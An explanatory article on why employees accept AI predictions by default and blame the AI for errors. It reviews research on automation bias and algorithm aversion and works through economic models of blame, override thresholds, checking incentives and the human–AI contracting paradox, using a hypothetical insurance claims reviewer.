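# Why employees accept AI predictions by default and blame the AI for errors

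## What it means to over-trust a prediction and blame the AI

Insurers, hospitals, banks and courts increasingly give their staff an AI prediction with each case, but the employee still makes the final decision. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have repeatedly found two habits among people in that position. They let predictions stand without checking them, and some hold the AI responsible when a prediction proves wrong. The everyday words "trust" and "blame" blur the distinctions needed to judge whether either habit is a mistake, and whose mistake it is.

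A hypothetical claims reviewer at an insurance company sees, with every claim, an AI's estimate of the chance that it is fraudulent and, below that, the word PAY or HOLD. She may or may not open the file before she signs. Her job used to be judging claims. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes the same change for case workers in general, who go from evaluating files to checking a computer system they may only partly understand, while their employers expect them to work faster.

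The number on the reviewer's screen is a prediction, while the word is a recommendation based on a rule that somebody at the company chose, such as "hold anything at 20% or above". The cut-off reflects a judgement about costs. If paying a fraudulent claim costs the company four times as much as holding up an honest one, then paying and holding are equally expensive on average at 20%. A company that cared more about its honest customers would set the cut-off higher. The reviewer makes the decision when she signs, and she overrides the recommendation if she signs against it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, make the same distinctions for judges and doctors. They add that people can treat a score alone as a recommendation, as when a doctor takes a high risk estimate as an instruction to order a test.

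This matters for blame because a prediction that a claim has an 8% chance of being fraudulent is not wrong just because the claim turns out to be fraudulent. If the AI's estimates are good, about eight in every hundred claims with that score are fraudulent, and under the 20% rule the company pays all of them. The prediction can be sound even if the cut-off is badly chosen, and the reviewer's name is on the result either way. Most experiments simplify this by scoring each output as right or wrong against a known answer, and the error rate is the share scored as wrong.

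### Trust and acceptance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, the taking or rejecting of advice. The reviewer can say whether she trusts the AI, but the company's log of her signatures records her reliance on it. A person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes an example from breast-cancer screening, where software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays helped some readers on some cases and led others into errors. The harmful effect could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the tool.

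Despite its name, over-trust is a behaviour. It means accepting an AI's outputs more often than their accuracy warrants, and many papers call it over-reliance. Default acceptance, by contrast, means letting an output stand, right or wrong, unless something prompts a check. If the AI is accurate enough, a reviewer can accept its outputs by default without over-trusting it.

### How much acceptance is too much

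Suppose the AI's recommendation is right on 95 of 100 claims, and the reviewer working alone would be right on 85. Suppose also that they would disagree on 16 claims, and that the AI is right on 13 of those.

On the other 84 claims she would have signed the same thing with the screen switched off. Her agreement there reveals nothing about whether she relied on the AI, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out of its measures for that reason. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into a formal definition. They write the level of reliance as

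$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the human's own first judgement. In words, it is how often the person goes with the AI when the two differ. A person over-relies when her $\gamma$ is higher than that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information.

If nothing in the files reveals which three of the 16 disagreements the AI has wrong, the rational reviewer should follow it on all 16. Her acceptance rate is then 100%, but she gets 95 claims right and is not over-trusting the AI. If the files do reveal those three errors, for example because a repair invoice predates the accident, she should override the AI on those three and follow it on the other 13, which gets 98 claims right. Accepting everything would then be over-trust and would lead to three more wrong decisions in every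 hundred. The same habit does more harm when the AI is less accurate. If the AI were right on only 80 claims in 100, accepting everything would leave her with five fewer correct decisions than ignoring it.

A reviewer can also override the AI at the right rate but on the wrong claims. If she overrides three times and picks the wrong three, her $\gamma$ is exactly ideal, but she ends up with 92 right, fewer than if she had never looked. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss and separate it from the loss that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. They measure both in payoffs instead of counting errors, so that a serious mistake weighs more than a trivial one. In a worked example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, but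 their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which predictions they follow.

Whether following an AI turns out well also depends partly on luck. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she should follow the AI. But if reliance is judged by its outcome, her choice counts as inappropriate on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, so following the AI is appropriate when it could be expected to do better than the human.

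Many experiments still judge reliance by its outcome. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measure over-reliance as agreement with incorrect advice. By that measure, the reviewer who cannot spot the AI's errors over-relies five times in every hundred claims, even though she is following the best policy available to her. Guo and colleagues point out that when a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet researchers using the outcome definition attribute most of the loss to people accepting bad advice. An experiment's figure for "over-reliance" is often just a count of the wrong outputs people accepted, and doesn't show that they should have acted differently.

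### Four outcomes and who might take the blame

Managers and customers rarely see the reviewer's strategy. They see one claim after it has gone wrong and ask who is at fault. The answer they can reasonably give depends on which of four things happened.

| The reviewer | The recommendation | The decision | Who might take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows | was right | right | Nobody. The reviewer and the AI may both get credit. |
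| follows | was wrong | wrong | The reviewer for not checking, the AI, its developer, or the manager who bought it or chose the cut-off |
| overrides | was right | wrong | Mainly the reviewer, who had the right answer on her screen |
| overrides | was wrong | right | Nobody for the result, though a manager may still object to the time spent or the departure from procedure |

The two wrong decisions may harm the company equally but affect the reviewer quite differently. If she follows a bad recommendation, the blame can fall on the AI or on other people as well as her. If she overrides a good one, the file shows that the recommendation was correct and that she signed the decision to reject it. Her blame cost is what she expects to lose personally in each case, in reputation, pay, job or liability. McLaughlin and Spiess represent the difference as an extra personal loss from a wrong override.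 In their example, a judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation and gets into trouble when the defendant commits a crime. Good overrides can be hard to see, because an honest customer whose claim she paid despite a HOLD has no reason to write in about it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a wrong automated output, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Alberdi and colleagues credit the phrase to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and co-workers, who studied pilots in simulated flights in the 1990s, when computers were taking over more cockpit work. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe pilots using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. An error of commission is acting on a wrong instruction, such as holding an honest claim whose papers are all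 in order. An error of omission is overlooking something because no alert appeared, such as paying a crudely forged claim because the screen showed PAY.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the same decade, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had a computerised aid that prompted them, and were told that it was fallible but that their gauges and map were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed an average of 3.92 times. Even so, the aided group responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68.

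Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as the later success of business-school students, and then to stake a bonus on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was better in all five experiments. People who had watched it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Later work suggests that aversion depends on the situation. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, in which people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. They tended to prefer humans when they thought AI less capable. The same reviewer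 might therefore accept an AI's fraud scores with little scrutiny but resist its opinion on a bereaved customer's hardship request.

### Three reasons to let a prediction stand

Suppose the reviewer accepted every recommendation last month. She may believe the AI is right more often than she is. If so, learning of a higher error rate should make her check more. But belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain how people use automated advice. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their automated aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when it was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, even though they could see instruments they knew to be perfect.

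Or she may be saving effort. Opening a file takes ten minutes, there are fifty more in the queue, and a check is worth the time only if errors are common or serious enough. Alberdi and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators can know a tool is unreliable and still rely on it to keep their attention for other tasks, especially under a heavy workload. Alberdi and colleagues dislike the word "complacency" here because it implies that the worker is at fault for what may be a defect of the tool. Such a reviewer would check more if she had fewer claims to get through, whatever she thought of the AI.

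Accepting the prediction may also protect her. If she follows it and the claim goes bad, she can blame the AI, but if she overrides it and the claim goes bad, she takes the blame alone. Changing whom the company punishes might remove that motive, but better accuracy figures or a shorter queue would not.

These motives would call for quite different remedies, but they look identical in the log. They also reinforce one another, since a reviewer who expects no trouble for following a prediction has less reason to spend ten minutes checking it. In Skitka's questionnaires, the students who made more errors tended both to believe that the aid made them more accurate and to say that it let them off-load responsibility. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theoretical model, fear of an audit or a public backlash makes people defer too much. Ordinary loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more sharply than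 equal gains, produces the same behaviour if people measure their losses from whatever the algorithm recommended. An employer could do something about the audits but much less about loss aversion. Much of the evidence from experiments and workplaces shows that people accepted an output but often doesn't establish why.

### Blame and accountability

Accepting a prediction to protect oneself works only if the employee can shift blame for errors to the AI. That depends on two kinds of accountability that are easily confused. Perceived accountability is about who people feel is responsible for an error, which can vary with the observer. The customer may blame the company, the manager may blame the reviewer, and the reviewer may blame the AI, either sincerely or as an excuse. Enforceable accountability is about who can be disciplined, sued or dismissed.

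People can see an AI as highly accountable even though no one can enforce that accountability. Adensamer and colleagues use a standard definition of accountability that includes the consequences an actor may face, and an AI has no salary, licence or career to lose. The company can retrain it or switch it off, which may well prevent the next error but doesn't discipline anyone. Only a person or a firm can answer for the bad claim, and the reviewer is the easiest to find because of her signature.

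Adensamer and colleagues worry about two outcomes. Responsibility may be divided among managers, developers, testers, auditors and case workers until nobody can tell who is responsible for a given decision, which they call a responsibility vacuum. Or the case worker may remain responsible while her real influence over the decision shrinks. They argue that employers cannot hold employees accountable for a system's discriminatory decisions without having enabled them to understand and question the system. This is a claim about fairness, and an employer who disagrees may still be able to dismiss the case worker.

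Making someone formally accountable also does not guarantee that she will feel accountable. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in their experiment, it had no significant effect on performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found the same pattern among students flying a simulator. The pilot comparison was post hoc, so it may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

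## Models in which following the AI is safer for the worker than overriding it

Economists have modelled how workers' fear for their position affects whether they follow an AI, and have reached opposite results. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people follow the algorithm too often because they face an extra penalty for a wrong override. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, argues that workers override too often because always following the algorithm makes them look dispensable. Both results depend on how much a worker loses from a wrong override compared with following a wrong output.

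### The override condition

Suppose a claims reviewer doubts the AI's recommendation on a claim. Let $r$ be her estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong. She receives blame $F$ if she follows a wrong recommendation, blame $O$ if she overrides a correct one, and no blame if she decides correctly.

If she follows, she expects to lose $rF$. If she overrides, she expects to lose $(1-r)O$, because the override is a mistake only when the AI was right. She therefore protects herself best by overriding when

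$$rF > (1-r)O, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > \frac{O}{O+F}.$$

If a worker would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the AI and for following a wrong output, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If she would be blamed nine times as much for a wrong override, she overrides only when she is more than 90% sure the AI is wrong.

If a worker is 80% sure that the AI is wrong on each of ten claims, and her confidence is justified, overriding it on all ten would produce two wrong decisions and following it would produce eight. An employer who minds both kinds of error equally would want her to override. But if her penalty for a wrong decision is 1 when she follows the AI ($F$) and 9 when she overrides it ($O$), her penalties would total 18 if she overrode and 8 if she followed. Following the AI is therefore safer for her, even though it produces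 six more errors.

A worker can have a high threshold for overriding the AI without over-trusting it. For the insurer that loses four times as much by paying a fraudulent claim as by holding an honest one, the right threshold depends on what the screen shows. When it shows HOLD, a wrong override means paying a fraud, so the company wants the worker to be 80% sure before she overrides. When it shows PAY, a wrong override only delays an honest customer's payment, so 20% is enough. Blame distorts her decisions when it makes her own ratio of $O$ to $F$ differ from the company's. For example, if her loss from paying a fraud against a HOLD were 16 instead of 4, her threshold there would rise from 80% to 94%.

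### Severity and the blame ratio

Under this condition, higher stakes do not make workers readier to override the AI if greater harm raises both blame terms, $O$ and $F$, in proportion. Multiplying both by ten, for example, leaves the threshold unchanged, because severity affects it only by changing the ratio between them.

| Effect of greater harm on her blame costs | $F$ | $O$ | She overrides if $r$ is above |
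|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harm grows | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Both costs rise tenfold | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Only the cost of a wrong override rises tenfold | 1 | 90 | 99% |
| Only the cost of following a wrong output rises tenfold | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The ratio could plausibly rise or fall as harm becomes more severe. After a death in a hospital, investigators who search the records for departures from the recommended treatment would raise $O$. Investigators who want to know why nobody checked the computer would raise $F$. Severe harm could therefore make people defer more in some hospitals and less in others. The condition also covers only how the worker acts on doubts she already has. Severe harm might make her look harder for errors, which would change $r$ but not the threshold.

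### A recommendation as a costly default

McLaughlin and Spiess put this trade-off into a principal-agent model, in which a principal depends on an agent's decisions. For example, the principal could be a court system and the agent a judge. The court system chooses the rule that turns the algorithm's data into a recommendation. The judge uses the recommendation, together with information the algorithm lacks, to decide whether to detain the defendant, which is the safe action, or release him, which is the risky one.

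The judge and the court system agree on what errors cost. Detaining a harmless defendant costs $c_I$, and releasing a dangerous one costs $c_{II}$. But a bad release against a recommendation to detain brings the judge an additional loss, $\Delta_{II}$. (A matching loss, $\Delta_I$, can apply when she wrongly detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing.) When the algorithm recommends detention, she releases only if her probability that it is wrong exceeds

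$$\frac{c_{II}+\Delta_{II}}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_{II}}.$$

This is the override condition with $F = c_I$ and $O = c_{II}+\Delta_{II}$. If each error carries a loss of 1 and the additional loss is 8, the threshold is again 90%.

In one example, the judge and the algorithm each have one piece of information about the case, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are independent, every value is equally likely, and a release turns out badly if they add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above a half. Both kinds of error carry a loss of 1. A judge working alone would be wrong in 25% of cases. With the recommendation and no additional loss, she would be wrong in 12.5%. An additional loss of 8 raises this to 16.5%.

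The kind of error also changes, which the overall error rate does not show. Bad releases against the algorithm's advice fall from about 3% of all cases to about 0.1%, while needless detentions on its advice rise from about 3% to about 10%. Nobody is likely to notice the needless detentions, because a jailed defendant cannot show that he would have behaved well if released. McLaughlin and Spiess point to similar asymmetries in medicine and hiring, where doctors are rarely sued over unnecessary tests and companies seldom learn that an applicant they rejected would have been good. If blame works this way, it should make people follow cautious recommendations much more than risky ones.

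McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the additional loss grows, the judge follows the algorithm at least as often, and that if the loss is large enough, she overrides it only when she is certain. The court system's losses never fall as the additional loss grows, because the judge's private knowledge goes unused. If she is afraid to override an algorithm that is less accurate than she is, its recommendations can do more harm than having none.

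McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge in this model reads the evidence correctly and wants the right outcome. Their proof that blame hurts the court system depends on the second assumption. They acknowledge that if a decision-maker's aims already differ from the organization's, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions. A manager who hires his friends is one example.

Their two explanations for the additional loss differ in how severity affects the threshold. With loss aversion, the additional loss is a fixed multiple of the loss from the error itself, so making every error ten times worse leaves the threshold unchanged. If the additional loss comes from an audit that is equally unpleasant whatever the size of the error, the threshold falls as errors become more severe. When both errors carry a loss of 1 and the audit adds 8, the threshold is the familiar 90%. If both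 errors now carry a loss of 10 and the audit still adds 8, then $F$ is 10, $O$ is 18 and the threshold falls to 64%. A judge who cares about the harm itself would become more willing to override, because the audit matters less by comparison.

In some workplaces, every override, even a correct one, means filling in a form or annoying a manager. In an extension of their model, McLaughlin and Spiess represent this as a penalty $d$ on each override, which raises the threshold for overriding to $(O+d)/(O+F)$. If $O$ and $F$ both equal 1, a penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. If $d$ is larger than $F$, the worker follows the AI even when she is certain it is wrong.

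### When the algorithm should recommend nothing

An employer who can't remove the blame can still change what the algorithm recommends. The best recommendation generally differs from the decision the algorithm would make on its own, because the human will combine it with other information and may overreact to it. If judges give too much weight to a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should usually recommend detention less often.

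The algorithm can also make no recommendation. In the example with two numbers, the best three-way rule for a judge who faces no additional loss is to recommend release when the algorithm's number is below one third, detention when it is above two thirds, and nothing in between. If the judge faces an additional loss for a wrong release against advice, both cut-offs move up. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some rule with a "no recommendation" option always does at least as well as the judge alone and the algorithm alone, provided that the judge faces no extra blame when the algorithm makes no recommendation. Put simply, they advise having the algorithm recommend an action only when there is reason to be confident that following it would improve on the unassisted decision.

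Withholding a middling risk score can similarly help a judge who would treat a 55% risk as an instruction to detain, because that distortion can do more harm than the missing information. It could only hurt a judge who faced no additional loss from overriding the algorithm, because she would lose information. In practice, though, a judge might suspect that a missing score was high, or worry about releasing someone the algorithm had not cleared.

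McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested several such rules in an online game where 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. The right decision depended on the applicant's personality type and the job they wanted. Participants knew the job, but the algorithm had only the personality type. Without recommendations, participants decided correctly 69.5% of the time. An algorithm that always recommended its own best guess raised this to 76.2%, about what it would have scored alone. An algorithm that gave no recommendation for personality types where the job could change the answer raised it to 78.8%.

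The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess had designed its recommendations around the sales and communications applicants, about whom participants were unsure. Participants could see that every engineering applicant was good, so they could override wrong recommendations about them. A version that combined this approach with withholding some recommendations scored 80.1%, a statistically indistinguishable result. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations should complement what people already know. It doesn't test whether withholding recommendations frees people from fear of blame, because participants' bonuses depended only on whether a decision was correct and no one risked extra blame by overriding.

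### When following the AI looks like incompetence

In Weitzner's model, a worker wants his manager to believe he is high-skill because his future pay depends on it. There is no separate penalty for a wrong override. The worker might be a treasury analyst who forecasts the firm's cash flow. He is equally likely to be high-skill or low-skill, and he knows which, but the manager doesn't. A high-skill analyst's own information is more accurate than the algorithm's, and a low-skill analyst's is less accurate. The manager judges the analyst's skill from the algorithm's forecast, the analyst's forecast and, eventually, the true figure.

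The firm would do best if low-skill analysts always reported the algorithm's forecast and high-skill analysts always reported their own. Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last, because only high-skill analysts would contradict the algorithm. Contradicting it would therefore prove that an analyst was skilled, even if his forecast turned out wrong.

In Weitzner's numerical example, the low-skill analyst is right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and the high-skill analyst 62%. Under the ideal arrangement, only high-skill analysts would override the algorithm, so the manager would be certain that anyone who overrode it was high-skill. If an analyst followed it and was right, she would be only 38% confident that he was high-skill. Low-skill analysts would therefore start overriding it too.

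As more low-skill analysts override the algorithm, an override becomes weaker evidence of skill, until a low-skill analyst has nothing to gain by overriding more often. In the example, this happens only when low-skill analysts follow the algorithm in about 1.5% of their disagreements with it. Analysts as a group are then right 58.5% of the time, about the same as they would be with no algorithm, so the firm has gained almost nothing from it. The algorithm alone would be right 60% of the time, and the ideal arrangement would be right 61% of the time.

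The override condition still applies if $F$ and $O$ measure lost reputation instead of punishment. When a low-skill analyst disagrees with the algorithm, he has a 45% chance of being right, so an employer interested only in accuracy would want him to follow it. But the manager takes following itself as a slight sign of low skill, so a wrong override damages his reputation a little less than following a wrong output does. In the example, $O$ is about four-fifths of $F$, which lowers his threshold for overriding from 50% to 45%, enough to make him override nearly every time.

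Weitzner also finds that low-skill workers override the algorithm more often when it is less accurate, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Overriding a less accurate algorithm sacrifices less accuracy. It also looks more impressive, because high-skill workers disagree with such an algorithm more often.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A long-term wage that did not depend on performance would remove the incentive to show off, but it might attract mainly low-skill workers. Hiding the algorithm's output from the manager would also remove that incentive, but the people who maintain the algorithm need to see the output, and the manager would lose a way to identify skilled workers.

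### Which model fits which job

The models differ most in which mistakes come to light. In Weitzner's model, the manager always learns the right answer because the cash flow arrives whatever the analyst reported. In bail or fraud decisions, the outcome often becomes visible only if the worker takes the risky action. Workers in those jobs tend to get little credit for a good override, while a bad one can end in a scandal, which favours McLaughlin and Spiess's result.

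Whether following the AI is safer also depends on what the person judging the worker wants to know. A malpractice court wants to know whether a doctor departed from accepted practice, while a manager deciding whether to keep an analyst wants to know whether he adds anything to the software. Weitzner's mechanism is strongest when the manager is still unsure, so the decisions have to be important but infrequent. If an analyst made hundreds of forecasts, the firm would soon learn his skill from the results. The model fits a new analyst who makes one large forecast each quarter well, but it fits the claims reviewer with fifty files in her queue poorly, as it does a judge with a secure post.

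Both pressures can act on the same person. A junior doctor might override a diagnostic tool to impress a supervisor on a case whose answer will be known by morning, and follow the same tool when a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit. Both pressures depend on someone other than the worker being able to see what the AI recommended. Otherwise, an override would look neither reckless nor clever, although loss aversion might still make the worker reluctant to depart from the advice.

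### Whether workers foresee blame correctly

Weitzner assumes that the worker can predict exactly what the manager will conclude from each choice. McLaughlin and Spiess need only assume that the judge expects extra blame for a wrong override, which makes her follow the AI too often whether or not anyone would blame her. If she believes that $O$ is nine times $F$ when the two are equal, she overrides only when she is at least 90% sure that the AI is wrong, instead of 50%, and her mistaken belief causes all the resulting errors.

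Judges may wrongly believe that following an algorithm's advice protects them from blame. The legal scholar Surden, quoted by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, argues that adopting the automated recommendation is the "safer route" for a judge, who can always point to the score. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky suggests that judges do behave as if a recommendation protects them. But in survey experiments, Ozer and colleagues found that the public blamed a judge no less for a mistake that followed an algorithm's advice, and not clearly more for one that went against it.

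That doesn't show whether judges are mistaken, because the public is only one source of blame. A doctor's $O$ depends mainly on courts and employers, who can enforce their view and may react differently from survey respondents.

There is better evidence that workers are right to fear looking dependent on AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) found that people switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often when they expected a researcher to review their AI use on a video call, even though the review could not affect their pay. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), evaluators marked workers down for using AI, and adopting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's evaluation slightly more than one wrong answer did. Workers in that study who expected a penalty were right that there was one, but this doesn't show that they judged its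 size correctly.

Experience may not correct a worker who misjudges the consequences of overriding the AI. A reviewer who never overrides it never finds out what would happen to her if she did so wrongly, and she may hear only about the colleague whose override went badly. If her fear is exaggerated, her employer could reduce it by showing her how it has treated past overrides. If her fear is accurate, those records would confirm it, and the employer would have to change how it treats overrides.

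## Models in which errors are too rare for the worker to check

The override condition applies to a worker who already doubts the AI. A claims reviewer usually has to open the file before she has reason to doubt the AI's prediction, and opening files takes effort. If the AI is nearly always right, she will rarely find an error. She may therefore sensibly decide not to look, even if nobody at her company would blame her for an override.

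### The checking condition

Let $p$ be the AI's error rate and $q$ the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. Let $b$ be the reviewer's personal stake, which is what she gains by catching an error instead of letting it through, and let $c$ be what a check costs her in time and effort. She gains $b$ only if the AI is wrong and she notices, so a check is worth her while only if

$$p \cdot q \cdot b > c.$$

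Suppose a check costs the worker \$2 and finds 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong on one claim in ten, she checks when an uncaught error would cost her more than \$25, because 0.1 × 0.8 × \$25 is \$2, the cost of the check. This threshold rises tenfold with each tenfold drop in the error rate, to \$250 at 1% and \$2,500 at 0.1%.

For most employees, $b$ is mainly the blame for following a wrong output, multiplied by the chance that anyone traces the error back to them. If a missed error would cost the reviewer \$1,000 but her company discovers only one in ten, her expected loss is \$100, and she checks only when the error rate is above 2.5%. A judge who follows a recommendation to detain can expect almost no blame, because needless detentions are so rarely discovered.

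A check is also useless to the worker if it can't change what she signs. Suppose she fears blame for a wrong override, so she overrides only when she is 90% sure the AI is wrong. If opening the file would leave her at most 80% sure, she has no reason to open it. Blame for overrides can therefore stop people from checking, as well as from acting on what they find.

### When the harm grows but the worker's stake does not

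If the employer loses $L$ from each uncaught error and also puts the cost of a check at \$2, it wants a check whenever $p \cdot q \cdot L > c$. With $L$ at \$10,000 and $b$ at \$1,000, the employer wants checks when the error rate is above 0.025%, but the reviewer makes them only when it is above 0.25%.

At an error rate of 0.1%, which lies between the two, a thousand claims contain one error on average. Checking them all would take the reviewer \$2,000 worth of effort. It would save the company an expected \$8,000 but save her only an expected \$800, so she opens none of the files.

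The company's loss from an error can grow almost without limit, but an employee can't lose much more than her job. If her stake stays at \$1,000, more severe harm just widens the gap:

| Company's loss from one missed error | Company wants a check above | Reviewer checks above |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| \$10,000 | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| \$100,000 | 0.0025% | 0.25% |
| \$1,000,000 | 0.00025% | 0.25% |

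Greater severity leads the worker to check more if it also raises her own stake. A nurse who would never forgive herself for a patient's death has a stake beyond anything in her employment contract, and she may check even when errors are so rare that a claims reviewer wouldn't. An employer could also raise workers' stakes by punishing them in proportion to the damage, up to dismissal. The model therefore predicts more checking of severe cases when workers feel the harm themselves or expect to be held responsible for it, and no change otherwise.

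### A better AI can let more errors through

An improvement in the AI can make the company's results worse, because the reviewer stops checking once the error rate falls below her threshold. With a stake of \$1,000, she checks an AI that is wrong on 0.3% of claims. She catches 80% of its errors, so 0.06% of all claims go wrong. If the company replaces it with an AI that is wrong on 0.2% of claims, she stops checking and all of those errors get through, more than three times as many as before. The new AI would need an error rate below 0.06% to produce better results than the old AI did with her checking.

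*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) has a similar result for effort in general. In one version of its model, people keep up full effort while the AI is unreliable, but once its reliability passes a threshold, they cut back abruptly and their productivity falls. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension between AI reliability and human effort for recruiters.

Fewer checks don't necessarily make the overall outcome worse, because the worker can use the time for something else. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who can either put more effort into each project or complete more projects. If she judges the AI's ability accurately, a better AI always raises her total output. She spends less effort on each project but completes enough extra ones to make up for it.

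If the worker overrates the AI, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. Suppose the claims reviewer believed that the AI was wrong on 0.1% of claims when the true figure was 0.5%. She would stop checking even though, with \$1,000 at stake, checking was in her own interest.

Underrating the AI does less damage in this model. Output still rises as the AI improves, though more slowly, and the firm may even profit from its workers' distrust. Because the firm pays for each use of the AI, it wants workers to do fewer projects, with more care, than they would choose to, which is roughly what workers who distrust the AI do.

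Qi and Wang's result is reassuring only for workers whose interests match their employer's. The worker in their model tries to get the most out of her limited time. The claims reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss from an error, so she can know the AI's error rate exactly and still check less than her employer would want.

### The human–AI contracting paradox

An employer could try to close the gap by raising $b$. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, and called the problem the human–AI contracting paradox. It arises because the employer can see whether the decision was right but not whether the reviewer looked at the file, and with a good AI the decision is nearly always right even if she didn't look.

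Suppose the insurer pays her a bonus for every correct decision. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus has to be \$250 to make her check. She would earn it on 99% of claims without opening a file and on 99.8% if she checked, so the insurer would pay about \$250 a claim for \$2 worth of effort. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would pay about \$2,500 a claim.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying the AI, by running it unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option can cost the firm less, even though it sounds perverse. Suppose the insurer can choose between an AI that is wrong on 3.5% of claims and one that is wrong on 1.75%, and a missed error still costs it \$10,000. Excluding the reviewer's ordinary wage, its average costs per claim are as follows.

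| | AI wrong on 3.5% | AI wrong on 1.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | \$350 | \$175 |
| Bonus for correct decisions, reviewer checks | \$141 | \$177 |
| Insurer can see the checks and pays \$2 for each | \$72 | \$37 |

When the insurer uses bonuses, it does best with the AI that makes twice as many errors. If the insurer could watch the reviewer work and pay her directly for checking, it would prefer the more accurate AI.

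A firm might prefer no AI at all for a related reason. Without a recommendation, a reviewer who doesn't open the file has to guess, and she will often guess wrong. Paying her for correct decisions then gives her a strong reason to open the file.

Fines would solve the problem if employees could pay them. At an error rate of 1%, the insurer could fine the reviewer \$250 for each missed error. If she checked every claim, her fines would average 50 cents a claim, so a payment of \$2.50 a claim would cover both the fines and her effort. But the necessary fine also rises tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, and soon exceeds what a claims reviewer could pay. The threat of dismissal is limited too, because she can lose no more than the value of her job.

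### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, ask whether a cleverer payment rule could avoid the paradox. They assume that pay can't fall below zero. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, they prove that the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \ge \frac{C}{p},$$

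where $C$ depends on how much effort the employer wants. Checking only a random sample of her work doesn't help, since the reviewer is then less likely to earn each bonus and the bonus has to be larger.

More complicated rules can cost the insurer less. At an error rate of 0.1%, the insurer could offer the worker about \$4,430 for each run of 1,000 claims without a mistake. That would make it worthwhile for her to check every claim, and it would cost about \$3.63 a claim on average instead of \$2,500. But if the error rate fell to 0.01%, the same scheme would cost \$26 a claim. Rewarding runs of 10,000 claims would bring the cost back down, but the worker could then lose the reward for months of careful work by missing one error.

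Yin and colleagues prove that, for a given set of tasks, the payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate $p$ approaches zero under any rule that depends only on which outputs were correct. However, their general lower bound on the payment grows much more slowly than $1/p$. For a risk-neutral worker, it grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, so a fall in the error rate from 10% to 0.1% triples the bound, while $1/p$ increases a hundredfold.

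Their solution is to plant errors. On a small share of tasks, chosen at random, the employer deliberately shows the worker a wrong output and pays a bonus if she corrects it. They call these sentinel tasks. If $\rho$ is the share of planted errors and $B$ the bonus, the reviewer has reason to check whenever

$$\rho \cdot q \cdot B > c.$$

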